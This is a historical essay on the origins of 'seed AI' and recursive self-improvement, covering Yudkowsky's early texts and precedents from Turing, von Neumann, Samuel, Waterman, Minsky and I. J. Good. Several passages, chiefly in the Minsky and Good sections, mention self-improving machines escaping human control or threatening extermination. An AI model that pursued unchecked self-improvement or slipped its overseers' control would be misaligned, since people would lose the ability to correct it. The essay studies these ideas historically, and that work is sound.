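# The Sources of Seed AI and Recursive Self-Improvement

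## What seed AI means and what counts as a source

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a system, introduced the term in the late 1990s. He defined it briefly in *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a message of 24 November to the Extropians list, where transhumanists (people who want to use technology to raise human abilities far beyond their present limits) discussed the future. Another member, Rob Harris, had dismissed talk of a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis. Yudkowsky replied that he had invented the term, then explained what it meant. A seed AI "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. After redesigning itself to be more intelligent, it "re-redesigns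 itself with that new intelligence", and so on, until it reaches either the limits of the available hardware or the intelligence it needs to create nanotechnology.

Source code is the text of the instructions that programmers write for a computer to carry out. In Yudkowsky's early texts, architecture means the overall design of a mind, that is, which parts it has, what each does and how they work together. Giving a program a new faculty, such as a sense for the structure of code comparable to human vision, changes its architecture, while speeding up its memory search does not.

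"Understands" is the hardest word in the definition. Two days later Harris asked how anyone would make a program understand, and Yudkowsky (1999) continued the exchange in *Re: seed AI*. Yudkowsky (2002) gave a partial answer in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which divides understanding into grades. At the lowest grade is the optimizing compiler, which translates source code into faster machine instructions without changing what the code does. Yudkowsky did not count that as real understanding. A program one grade higher would recognize what two differently built pieces of code have in common because it knew what they were for.

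Hardware and nanotechnology are different kinds of stopping point. Hardware limits what better software can achieve. Nanotechnology, the ability to build objects to atomic specification, would let the system make new hardware and raise that limit. This would end the purely software stage, but the system's intelligence could keep rising.

The 1999 message does not specify how intelligent the system is at the start. The low starting point comes from *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a strategy document in which a seed AI is "initially dumber than human" and improves itself until it passes human ability. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky later founded, keeps the low starting point but adds that the program rewrites itself without human intervention. This is stricter than Yudkowsky's view around 2002, when *Levels of Organization* described a long period in which programmers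 and program would improve the system together, with the programmers doing most of the work.

### The claims inside the idea

Put together from these texts and from Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, an essay on what follows once machines surpass people, the idea comes apart into seven claims:

- Machines can design machines.
- The designer and the thing it designs are the same system.
- The system works on its own code and design.
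- It starts below human level.
- Each gain in intelligence helps produce the next.
- Growth comes in stalls and sudden jumps.
- The process ends far above human intelligence.

An earlier author may have held some of these ideas and never considered the rest. For instance, a machine that designs machines need not work on itself. I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and his argument also works for a line of separate machines, each building its successor. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggests in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that the difference may be small. After enough rewriting, little of the original code would remain, so one could equally describe the system as building a different system that is better at the same goals. That is a fair point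 about identity, but it is less helpful for history, since someone can imagine a line of improving machines without thinking of a program that edits its own code.

The low starting point needs the most defence. If a program must already match its programmers before it can improve on their work, building a seed AI is no easier than building a human-level AI by hand. Yampolskiy reports that some critics go further and argue that the process requires greater-than-human ability even to start. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky conceded that a weak AI would at first manage only small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supplied, and that nobody could rely on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". But he still held that a program might begin contributing before it equalled a human overall, because it does not get bored and can run long sequences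 of simple steps very fast.

Even if each gain helps produce the next, the total gain can be limited. Suppose each improvement makes possible a further one half its size. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so the total gain never exceeds twice the first. If each improvement makes possible another of equal or greater size, the total has no such limit. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called the level at which gains become self-sustaining the Transcend Point, and predicted "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". Self-sustaining growth could also be smooth, so his prediction of a bottleneck and a sharp rise is a separate claim.

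The philosopher Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastic superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and added in its support that if all humans operate at much the same level, every mind might get stuck there. He thought this unlikely because human brains do not redesign themselves, so they are little evidence about a system that does.

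### Four ways a program can change itself

Many programs change as they run, and writers have used "learning" and "self-improvement" for very different cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask which part of the program changes and which stays fixed.

Ordinary learning changes the information a program stores. A spam filter counts the words in messages that its user throws away, and as the counts grow, it classifies new messages more accurately. The procedure for counting and classifying stays the same.

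Tuning parameters changes the settings of a procedure. A chess program might contain a number for the value of a knight relative to a pawn. It plays thousands of games against copies of itself that use slightly different numbers, and keeps the numbers the winners used. It then plays better, but it searches for moves the same way and is no better at tuning. Yampolskiy puts genetic algorithms in this category. These programs generate many variants of a solution and breed from those that score best on a fixed measure. He expects the easy improvements to come early and later ones to be rarer and smaller.

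A program that changes its own rules goes further. Suppose a program uses heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases first". It records which heuristics lead to results, finds that the extreme-cases heuristic wastes time on a certain kind of problem, and replaces it with a narrower version. If heuristics also guide its search for new heuristics, a good change can speed up later changes, and something like recursive self-improvement has begun. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko worked this way, and *The Plan to Singularity* calls it the best existing example of a seed AI, although that label was generous under the definition of November 1999.

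A program that redesigns itself can change in ways its programmers did not build in. Suppose its heuristics keep failing on geometry because it cannot represent shapes. It works out what an ability to represent them would require, writes the code, connects it to the rest of the system and, if necessary, replaces the heuristics with another method. The next redesign then starts from a different kind of mind. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* distinguishes an AI that does not understand its architecture, which "can only optimize optimizers", from one that does and can therefore write new abilities.

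Editing its own code is not enough to make a program a seed AI. Yampolskiy notes that some computer viruses constantly rewrite themselves to escape detection, but they gain no ability by doing so. His other example, a program that optimizes other programs for speed and is run on its own code, is closer to recursive self-improvement. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes it finds nothing left to improve. The reason is general: a faster optimizer still looks for the same kinds of inefficiency, so it stops improving once it has removed them from itself. It could continue only if a pass also enabled it to look for new kinds.

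For hardware, Yampolskiy would count a system that engineered a faster type of memory, but not one that merely acquired more memory of a type it already had, since the extra memory would make it no better at improving itself.

Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky define "weak" and "strong" self-improvement differently. Yampolskiy calls it weak when a program optimizes its parameters, and strong when the improvement is recursive. In Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization*, improvement is weak when a constant improver works on a growing stock of material. His examples are evolution working on the genes of early humans, and human brains adding to human culture. Culture accelerates because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it stay much the same. Improvement is strong, in his sense, when the gains improve the improver itself. An early writer who describes only accelerating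 progress has therefore not described a seed AI.

### What counts as a source

Yudkowsky has a good claim to the term "seed AI". In the exchange of November 1999, Harris remembered a thread on a philosophy list about eight months earlier in which the term seemed to mean artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computer programs. Yudkowsky answered that he had published the term before then, and that others might have reinvented it with another meaning. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (Yudkowsky, 1998), his announcement of 7 September 1998, predates that thread by about half a year. It lists a chapter called "Seed AIs" and offers "The Art of Seed AIs" as an alternative title for the whole work. Someone else may still have used the term earlier.

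None of this shows that the idea behind the term was new, and Yudkowsky has not claimed that it was. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) credits Good with the thesis that a machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could then build a still smarter one. Tracing the idea's origins means asking how much each earlier work resembles seed AI and whether it reached Yudkowsky.

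The strongest kind of source is a documented one, a work that Yudkowsky names or discusses in his own texts. Eurisko, for example, appears in *Singularity Analysis* in 1998 and in several later texts. But a mention alone does not establish what he took from a work. The September 1998 announcement credits Max More with challenging the step from human-level to superhuman AI. That challenge prompted the text, but More did not supply its central idea and doubted its conclusion.

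A writer can also get an idea through an intermediary. In 2002 *Levels of Organization* listed six writers who had speculated that superhuman AI would soon follow human-level AI. The list includes the roboticist Hans Moravec and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, but not Good. If one of the six had repeated Good's argument, Yudkowsky could have learned it without reading Good's paper. Showing this requires evidence that the intermediary's text contains the idea and that Yudkowsky knew that text before he wrote his own.

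The remaining possibility is a precedent, a work with a similar idea that Yudkowsky may never have seen. Yampolskiy begins with quotations from Alan Turing, Good, Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann, all of whom wrote decades before Yudkowsky. The quotations are good evidence that parts of the idea were already in print, but no evidence that Yudkowsky had read them. People who think hard about programs that write programs may well reach similar conclusions independently.

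Missing citations prove little about what an author knew. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2001), a book-length text on giving such a system goals that are safe for people, does not list Good in its references. But the surviving edition gives an access date of November 2012 for one of the listed web pages, so part of the list was edited later. The 2013 credit to Good is strong evidence of what Yudkowsky knew that year, but poor evidence of what he knew in 1998.

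### The early texts and their dates

Yudkowsky put most of these texts on the web and kept revising them, so a copyright year does not date every sentence. The surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity*, version 1.0.10, bears the years 1999 and 2000, a last-change date of 25 April 2001, and a note that much of the plan had become obsolete since the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. Messages to the Extropians list often give firmer dates. For example, *Singularity Analysis* bears only the year 1998, but Yudkowsky (1998) included long extracts from it in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, a message he sent on 7 September, about an hour after announcing "Coding a Transhuman AI".

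- 18 November 1996: "Staring into the Singularity", by the announcement of Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. It is background to seed AI more than a statement of it. Two years later Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, described its passage on ever-faster computers as an illustration of positive feedback, and said that it ignored increases in intelligence as opposed to speed.
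- 7 September 1998: "Coding a Transhuman AI", first version, which the announcement describes as temporary and about half complete at 210 kilobytes.
- 1999–2000: "The Plan to Singularity".
- 18 May 2000: "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", the rewritten version, which Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, presented as a guide to building "a self-improving or 'seed' AI".
- 18 May 2001: "General Intelligence and Seed AI". The version history in *Creating Friendly AI* gives this as the day on which Yudkowsky split "Coding a Transhuman AI" in two. *Creating Friendly AI* itself, the other half, reached version 1.0 on 15 June.
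- 21 April 2002: "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", in the draft that Yudkowsky (2002), in *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, announced as a chapter for a forthcoming book. The book came out only in 2007, as the collection edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, *Artificial General Intelligence*, so the chapter's arguments are about five years older than its publication date.

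## Self-improving machines in early AI research, 1950 to 1968

The oldest precedents date from the first years of electronic computers, when programming was slow and a few mathematicians wondered whether machines could do some of it. Most of the claims that make up the idea of seed AI appeared in this period, though usually separately.

### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted a machine that could answer questions so well that an interrogator could not reliably tell it from a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage, and that the main difficulty would be writing the program. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (Sixty thousand digits a day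 comes to about 1.1 billion in fifty years, so his two figures agree.)

Turing therefore proposed to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then to educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. In *Self-improving AI*, the engineer John Storrs Hall (2007) estimated that bringing up a child, which takes part of an adult's time for twenty years, requires less than 1 per cent of the labour of programming an adult mind directly. Hall also argued that because adults can still learn, anyone programming an adult mind would have to write the ability to learn anyway, and might as well write it first and let the machine acquire the rest.

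Turing had tried this on a small scale with a simple child machine that tended to repeat whatever came before a reward and avoid whatever came before a punishment. He taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Rewards and punishments carry very little information, so he also wanted the teacher to give the machine statements and orders in a symbolic language. Some of these would be about how to reason, such as an order not to use a slower method once another has been proved quicker. The teacher might supply such rules, or the machine might work them out from experience. A machine that worked out its own rules would go beyond ordinary learning, because it would change how it thinks as well as what it knows.

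Turing recognized that a learning machine could change only some of its rules. The rules by which a machine operates are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, so he accepted that they cannot change. Learning changes only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", while the rules that govern the learning stay fixed. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change while it stays in place.

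The child program itself could improve only if a human rewrote it, and Turing expected the first version to be poor. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. A seed AI would have to do the experimenter's work itself. Turing did not suggest that a machine might do this, but the following year I. J. Good wrote, in a book review quoted on the web page *recursive self-improvement*, that a machine would probably cross the threshold of human intellect if it "could do its own programming".

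### Von Neumann's complexity barrier

One general reason to doubt that a machine could do the experimenter's job is that a machine seems bound to be more complicated than any machine it builds. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a complete description of the product as well as rules for assembling it. Each generation of machines would then be simpler than the last.

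The mathematician John von Neumann discussed whether a machine can make something as complicated as itself, or more so, in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and at greater length in lectures at Illinois in December 1949, which appeared in print only in 1966. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved an object's actions can be. He pointed out that living organisms contradict the argument, drawn from machine tools, that a machine can only make things less complicated than itself. Organisms make others like themselves, and through evolution have produced descendants far more complicated than their ancestors. Since nobody understood organisms well enough to say how, he tried to show the same thing with imaginary machines whose every part he could specify.

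His machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and muscles. Component A, the constructor, takes a coded description of any machine, collects the right parts and assembles that machine, using up the description. Component B makes two copies of any description. Component C controls the other two. It has B copy the description and A build from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the finished machine and releases them together.

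When the machine is given a description of A, B and C, it builds another A, B and C, attaches a copy of the description, and so reproduces itself. No component has to contain a plan of the whole, because the description is a separate object that B can copy without interpreting. If the description also includes another device D, the offspring will have D even though the parent did not.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain size can make only simpler machines. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others "of higher potentialities than itself", so a maker need not always be more complicated than its product. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of simple parts, but said he had no good estimate. Hall reports that von Neumann called it the "complexity barrier", though in these lectures he used the terms "critical size" and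 "minimum level".

Von Neumann's idea of an explosion above a threshold sounds much like later accounts of self-improving AI. Turing had used a similar image when he compared some minds to a nuclear pile above critical size, in which one idea sets off many more. But despite the word "explosive," von Neumann's scheme explains how a machine could pass on a better design, not where the better design comes from. In the 1948 lecture he noted that when a machine builds something larger than itself, the extra complexity is already in the instructions someone gave it.

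The only source he described was random mutation. A random change to the description of D produces offspring that have a different D and can pass it on, but a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Recursive self-improvement requires improving the part that makes the improvements, and in this scheme random changes do the most damage there.

In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann listed five questions about automata and promised to answer yes to those about construction and self-reproduction. The last question, which he knew he had not settled, was whether machines building machines could progress from simpler and less efficient types to more complicated and more efficient ones. He said an answer would mean little until someone stated the question more clearly, and in particular defined "efficiency". According to the history *From Idea to Reality*,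 he saw self-reproduction as a means of getting complex machines that could solve real problems, so this question mattered most for his purposes.

### Three sentences at Dartmouth

Self-improvement became an official topic of AI research at about the time the field got its name. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) lists seven aspects of the AI problem. The fifth, "Self-Improvement", is three sentences long. They state that a truly intelligent machine will probably do things "which may best be described as self-improvement", that some schemes for this exist and deserve further study, and that the question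 can probably also be studied in the abstract.

That is the whole item, and it does not name any of the schemes, or say which part of the machine would change or how anyone would recognize an improvement. It also does not suggest that one improvement would make the next easier. It treats self-improvement as something an intelligent machine would do, whereas in seed AI self-improvement is how a machine becomes intelligent.

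The research plans attached to the proposal add little on the subject. Shannon wanted to work on information theory and brain models, and McCarthy on the relation of language to intelligence. Rochester wanted machines to show originality, which he thought would require some randomness, but he warned against adding it carelessly. He expected "chaos", followed by a halt, if a computer executed a random number as an instruction every 10,000 steps. Minsky's plan is the most interesting in hindsight. He hoped for a machine that would build an abstract model of its environment, though not yet of itself, and try out solutions inside the model before acting.

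### Friedberg's random instructions

A few years later Richard Friedberg, working at IBM, tried a more careful version of what Rochester had warned against. In "A Learning Machine" (1958) he simulated a simple computer running a program of 64 instructions, and set it tasks such as computing the logical AND of two binary digits, which is 1 only if both digits are 1. A second program, the learner, began with random instructions and ran them. It kept a score for each instruction, raised the scores when the whole program succeeded, and occasionally replaced instructions at random, tending to keep those with a record of success.

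The machine learned a few extremely easy tasks, but it took on the order of a thousand times as long as one would expect from trying random programs until one worked. Friedberg and two colleagues published a series of modifications in 1959. With these modifications and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the method did only a little worse than chance.

Friedberg's learner had difficulty improving programs because the value of an instruction depends on the instructions around it. Half of a correct program usually gets no more answers right than nonsense does, so the scores contained almost no information about which instructions to keep. Changing one instruction at a time made improvement even harder, since most improvements needed several changes at once. Of the early experiments, Friedberg's work comes closest to a machine rewriting code, but the learner had no information about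 what any of the code was for, and the learner's own code never changed.

### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel, also at IBM, had much more success by allowing his program to change less. It played checkers (draughts) by looking several moves ahead and scoring the positions it might reach. The score was a weighted sum of board features, such as how freely each side could move. The program chose its move by working back from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a version that adjusted the weights itself.

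To adjust its weights, the program needed a way to tell good weights from bad, and its only measure was the scoring formula it was trying to improve. Samuel got round this by using the search, because a score reached by looking ahead depends less on the formula's accuracy than a score read directly off the board. Suppose the program rates a position slightly favourable, and a move later the search shows it to be very favourable. The first rating was probably too low, so the features that counted in the position's favour deserve more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with such corrections and set the weights accordingly.

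The program could also change which features it used. Samuel supplied 38, of which 16 were active at a time. After each move, the program put a mark against the least useful active feature. When a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the front.

For training, the program played as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula during a game, while Beta kept its formula fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula for the next game. If Alpha lost three times, the program set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero, on the assumption that the formula had gone wrong and needed a large change.

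In the first series of 28 games, Alpha played very badly at the start, won six of its second seven games, and by the end was playing at a level people described as "better-than-average". It lost five of the last seven, but results against Beta are a poor guide to strength, since Beta inherited Alpha's improvements. The learning was erratic, so Samuel made the program slower to introduce new features and to copy Alpha's formula to Beta. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before, though a programming error had stopped Beta from updating for part of that series.

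Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat its programmer at checkers. This is useful evidence for one part of the seed AI idea, that a program can start out worse than its programmer and end up better. But the program improved only at checkers, and with a good deal of help. Learning could not alter the place of one feature, the advantage in pieces, in the program's score. Samuel explained that without this fixed feature, the program might have settled on features that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board, and it would then have predicted its own scores perfectly without learning anything.

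The list of features was the more serious limit. Samuel agreed that the program ought to invent its own features, but wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so. Once the program had found good weights for the features on the list, it had nothing else to improve. His second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), replaced the weighted sum with tables that could account for combinations of features. The program played much better but still could not beat checkers masters. Samuel was blunter in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983). He wrote that the weight-adjusting method had soon approached a plateau, and that even players below master level had found weaknesses in the later version and steered it into positions it played very badly. He called the program's progress "more a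 triumph of brute speed" than proof that the method was any good. He now planned to rely on teachers again, by getting checkers masters to explain their reasoning and putting that into the program.

### Waterman's poker rules

Samuel's program could change the numbers in its formula but could not write new rules. Donald Waterman (1968) tried to remove that restriction in *Machine Learning of Heuristics*, his Stanford doctoral thesis on draw poker. In most programs of the time, the heuristics were written into the main code, and a programmer had to change them by hand. Waterman wrote each heuristic as a separate rule outside the main program, so that the program could find, evaluate, and change or replace it.

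In a simplified example, the program has an ordered list of rules, each pairing a type of situation with a bet, and it follows the first rule that fits. Suppose one rule is to bet high with a strong hand. A cautious opponent will fold, and the program will win very little. The program can correct this by placing a narrower rule above the old one, to bet low with a strong hand if the opponent is cautious. The old rule still applies to everyone else. Because the rules are separate, the program can trace a bad bet to the rule that caused it, which Friedberg's learner could not do with its instructions.

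Waterman also had to revise the usual definition of a heuristic as a rule that reduces the time spent searching for a solution. A program that makes up its own rules will make up some useless ones, and it has to compare them with the useful ones. He therefore treated usefulness as something to measure, by how much search a rule needs and what share of problems it gets right.

He trained the program in three ways: with a human trainer, with an automatic trainer, and in ordinary play without explicit training. He then gave each resulting set of rules the same proficiency test as a set he had written by hand. He found that a small number of rules and training trials was enough to produce a "thorough and effective" set for betting.

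That made it the most advanced of the working programs in one respect, since it could add rules that nobody had written. But it learned to make only one decision in one game, and it started with considerable help. Even the version without explicit training was given a set of logical statements about poker for judging its play. More importantly, the rules were about betting. The main program's procedures for creating and revising rules stayed the same, so better betting rules did not make it better at finding new ones. In Turing's comparison, the program could pass new laws but could not change the constitution. Hall wrote in 2007 that decades of learning programs had followed the same pattern and that all had eventually stalled.

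### Minsky's prediction

Two years before Waterman finished his thesis, Minsky had described what such programs lacked. His article "Artificial Intelligence" appeared in *Scientific American* in September 1966, and the magazine printed an extract fifty years later as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding" of how it solves problems and the ability to tell when a change had made it better. He saw no reason why a machine could not have both. If it had a model of its own workings, it could apply its ordinary problem-solving ability to improving itself.

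Minsky thought existing programs were "not quite smart enough" for this and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. This resembles von Neumann's barrier, with software in place of machine parts. Once people had written programs past this barrier, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. In a passage that the magazine's extract omits but Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky predicted that as the machine improves "both itself and its model of itself", people would begin to see everything they associate with consciousness, intuition and intelligence. He found it hard to say how close this threshold was, and he doubted whether people would keep control of the machines afterwards.

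Minsky's account is very close to the definition of seed AI that Yudkowsky gave in a message in November 1999. Both describe a single system working on itself, whereas Good's argument, published the year before Minsky's article, needs only machines that design better machines. Both also make improvement depend on self-understanding, unlike Friedberg's blind changes and von Neumann's mutations. Both include a self-model as well. Yudkowsky wrote in the same message that a seed AI would need self-awareness, by which he meant "reflexive self-modeling" and not conscious experience.

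It is less certain that Minsky thought the process could start from a low level, because he did not say how intelligent the program would have to be. But he expected the signs of intelligence to appear as the machine improved, which suggests that it would begin without most of them. On that reading, he too saw self-improvement as a route to human-level intelligence and beyond, and not as something that only a brilliant machine could start.

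Minsky was also less explicit about the feedback between one improvement and the next, which Yudkowsky spelled out. In Minsky's article, the program uses its problem-solving ability to improve itself, and the improvement presumably includes that ability, so the next attempt should go better. The word "rapid" and the better self-model at each step suggest that he had this feedback in mind, but he did not say outright that each gain would help to produce the next.

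Minsky wrote of a program improving "itself" without saying what it would change, whereas Yudkowsky named both source code and architecture. The distinction matters because Samuel's program also improved itself, in a sense, though it changed only numbers and a choice of features. Yudkowsky also said where the process would stop, while Minsky said only that it would leave "intellectually superior beings" on earth.

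Even so, the 1966 passage may be the closest precedent for seed AI from this period. It appeared in a widely read magazine, so Yudkowsky could easily have read it or heard the idea from someone who had. But his 1999 message does not mention Minsky or any other predecessor, and the close resemblance alone does not establish the article as a source.

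## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and its route to the 1990s

Minsky's program would improve itself because it had a model of its own workings. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, made a similar prediction without asking how a machine might understand itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine far cleverer than people could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument takes up about a page of a paper more than fifty pages long.

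### An argument older than the paper

Good's paper came out in 1965 in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. According to a note on its first page, he had already spoken on the subject at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, more than two years before Minsky's article appeared.

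Good refers readers to three of his earlier pieces on the intelligence explosion: the 1951 book review, a lecture, and a chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence. He gave the lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, and IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is a rather sceptical discussion of the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that would learn to tell shapes apart.

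Near the end, Good considered what would happen if such work succeeded. Once someone had designed a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, people could use it to design a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, also dates the argument to 1959. The 1965 paper mainly adds to the lecture a definition of the machine and the phrase "intelligence explosion".

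In the remark from the 1951 review, a machine crosses the threshold of human intellect by doing its own programming, so it starts below human level and works on itself. Both features are part of seed AI, but Good's later argument doesn't depend on either.

### From the definition to the last invention

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

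The argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine is fairly strong. If people managed to design the first one, and it is far better than people at design, it should be able to improve on their work. But the definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large team would presumably build it. A machine cleverer than each of the engineers might still be unable to do better than all of them together. Its owners could solve this problem by building more such machines and having them cooperate, if they could afford to.

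The definition also does not show that anyone can build an ultraintelligent machine. Good addressed this question by responding to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in August 1962 that a machine with human intelligence was not worth building, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good accepted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

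Max More doubted this step in the 1990s, and Good gave no reason for it. Doubling the equipment might produce a mind that thinks twice as fast, or two ordinary minds, and neither would obviously far surpass every human at everything. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, raised the problem with speed by asking whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

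The condition of docility is also odd, because people are supposed to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it must cooperate before they know how to control it. In the lecture, Good had wanted people to give the machines the right aim, which at least makes this the designers' task, but he did not explain how they could do it.

### Why a better machine need not mean an explosion

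Good showed, at most, that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. An intelligence explosion requires much more than that, so Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We…* is too generous when it introduces his passage as "a simple and elegant proof".

If each gain is only half the size of the last, ability levels off, even though every machine in the series can design a better one, as Good claimed.

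Later designs may also be harder to find. In a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published in March 2000, Yudkowsky described an argument that he and others had made half-seriously. In that argument, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. If AIs running on those computers take over, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next three take one year, six months and three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

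This works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each takes twice as much thinking as the one before, the extra speed offsets the extra work, and every doubling still takes two years. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the problems get harder compared with how quickly the designers get better, but Good discussed only the designers.

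Good had some reasons to expect large gains. In the lecture he called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and pointed out that people could direct artificial selection intelligently, which suggests that the brain is far from the best possible design. In the paper he guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. If so, good design would reduce the number of components needed by a factor of ten thousand. That would be a very large improvement, but it gives no reason to expect another of the same size.

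The objection weakens Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow more than it weakens his practical conclusions. His first machine by definition far surpasses every human, so even if it never designed anything better than itself, it would leave human intelligence behind and could take over the work of inventing. Shrinking gains are a much more serious problem for a seed AI, which starts below human level and never reaches it if the gains run out early.

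Progress could also stop before anyone builds the machine that Good's argument assumes. Vinge allowed that if people failed to automate the design work that better hardware requires, improvement would level off. They would have some very powerful computers, but none that could design better ones, so there would be no runaway improvement.

### How Good expected people to build it

Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. Most of the 1965 paper is therefore about memory and meaning, and very little of it is about machines that design machines.

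The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a single element of consciousness, such as a word, corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that excite one another and stay active together for about half a second. Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group inside the assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly becomes active next.

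One of his examples is a person reciting the digits of pi from memory. A single digit doesn't determine the next, because every digit has many different successors. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six always determine what follows. For instance, 415926 leads to 5. Good supposed that each digit has an assembly whose subassemblies fade at different rates. Those still active at any moment would indicate which digits came recently and in what order, which would be enough to activate the next digit's assembly.

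He explained meaning in a similar way. A statement leaves some subassemblies active, which incline the listener towards some thoughts and away from others. Two statements have nearly the same meaning for a listener if they leave similar subassemblies active, or at least have similar effects.

Good argued that a brain saves a great deal of space by storing meanings rather than wordings. If every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored each wording separately would need 10,000 links to associate one proposition with another, instead of the single link needed between their meanings. He expected a machine to need to save space in the same way. He also thought it would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and an ordinary computer could hardly keep all their associations within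 immediate reach. He suggested artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, in which more accurate tuning would make a stronger connection.

The psychologist Peter Milner had pointed out that, without inhibition, Hebb's assemblies would spread until they filled the whole cortex. To prevent this, Good added a central control that suppresses activity when it is high and encourages it when it is low. So he was familiar with feedback that limits growth, but he did not ask whether similar feedback would limit an intelligence explosion.

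Good estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. To judge whether that was worthwhile, he used an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes. On these figures, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending that amount, if the machine proved beneficial.

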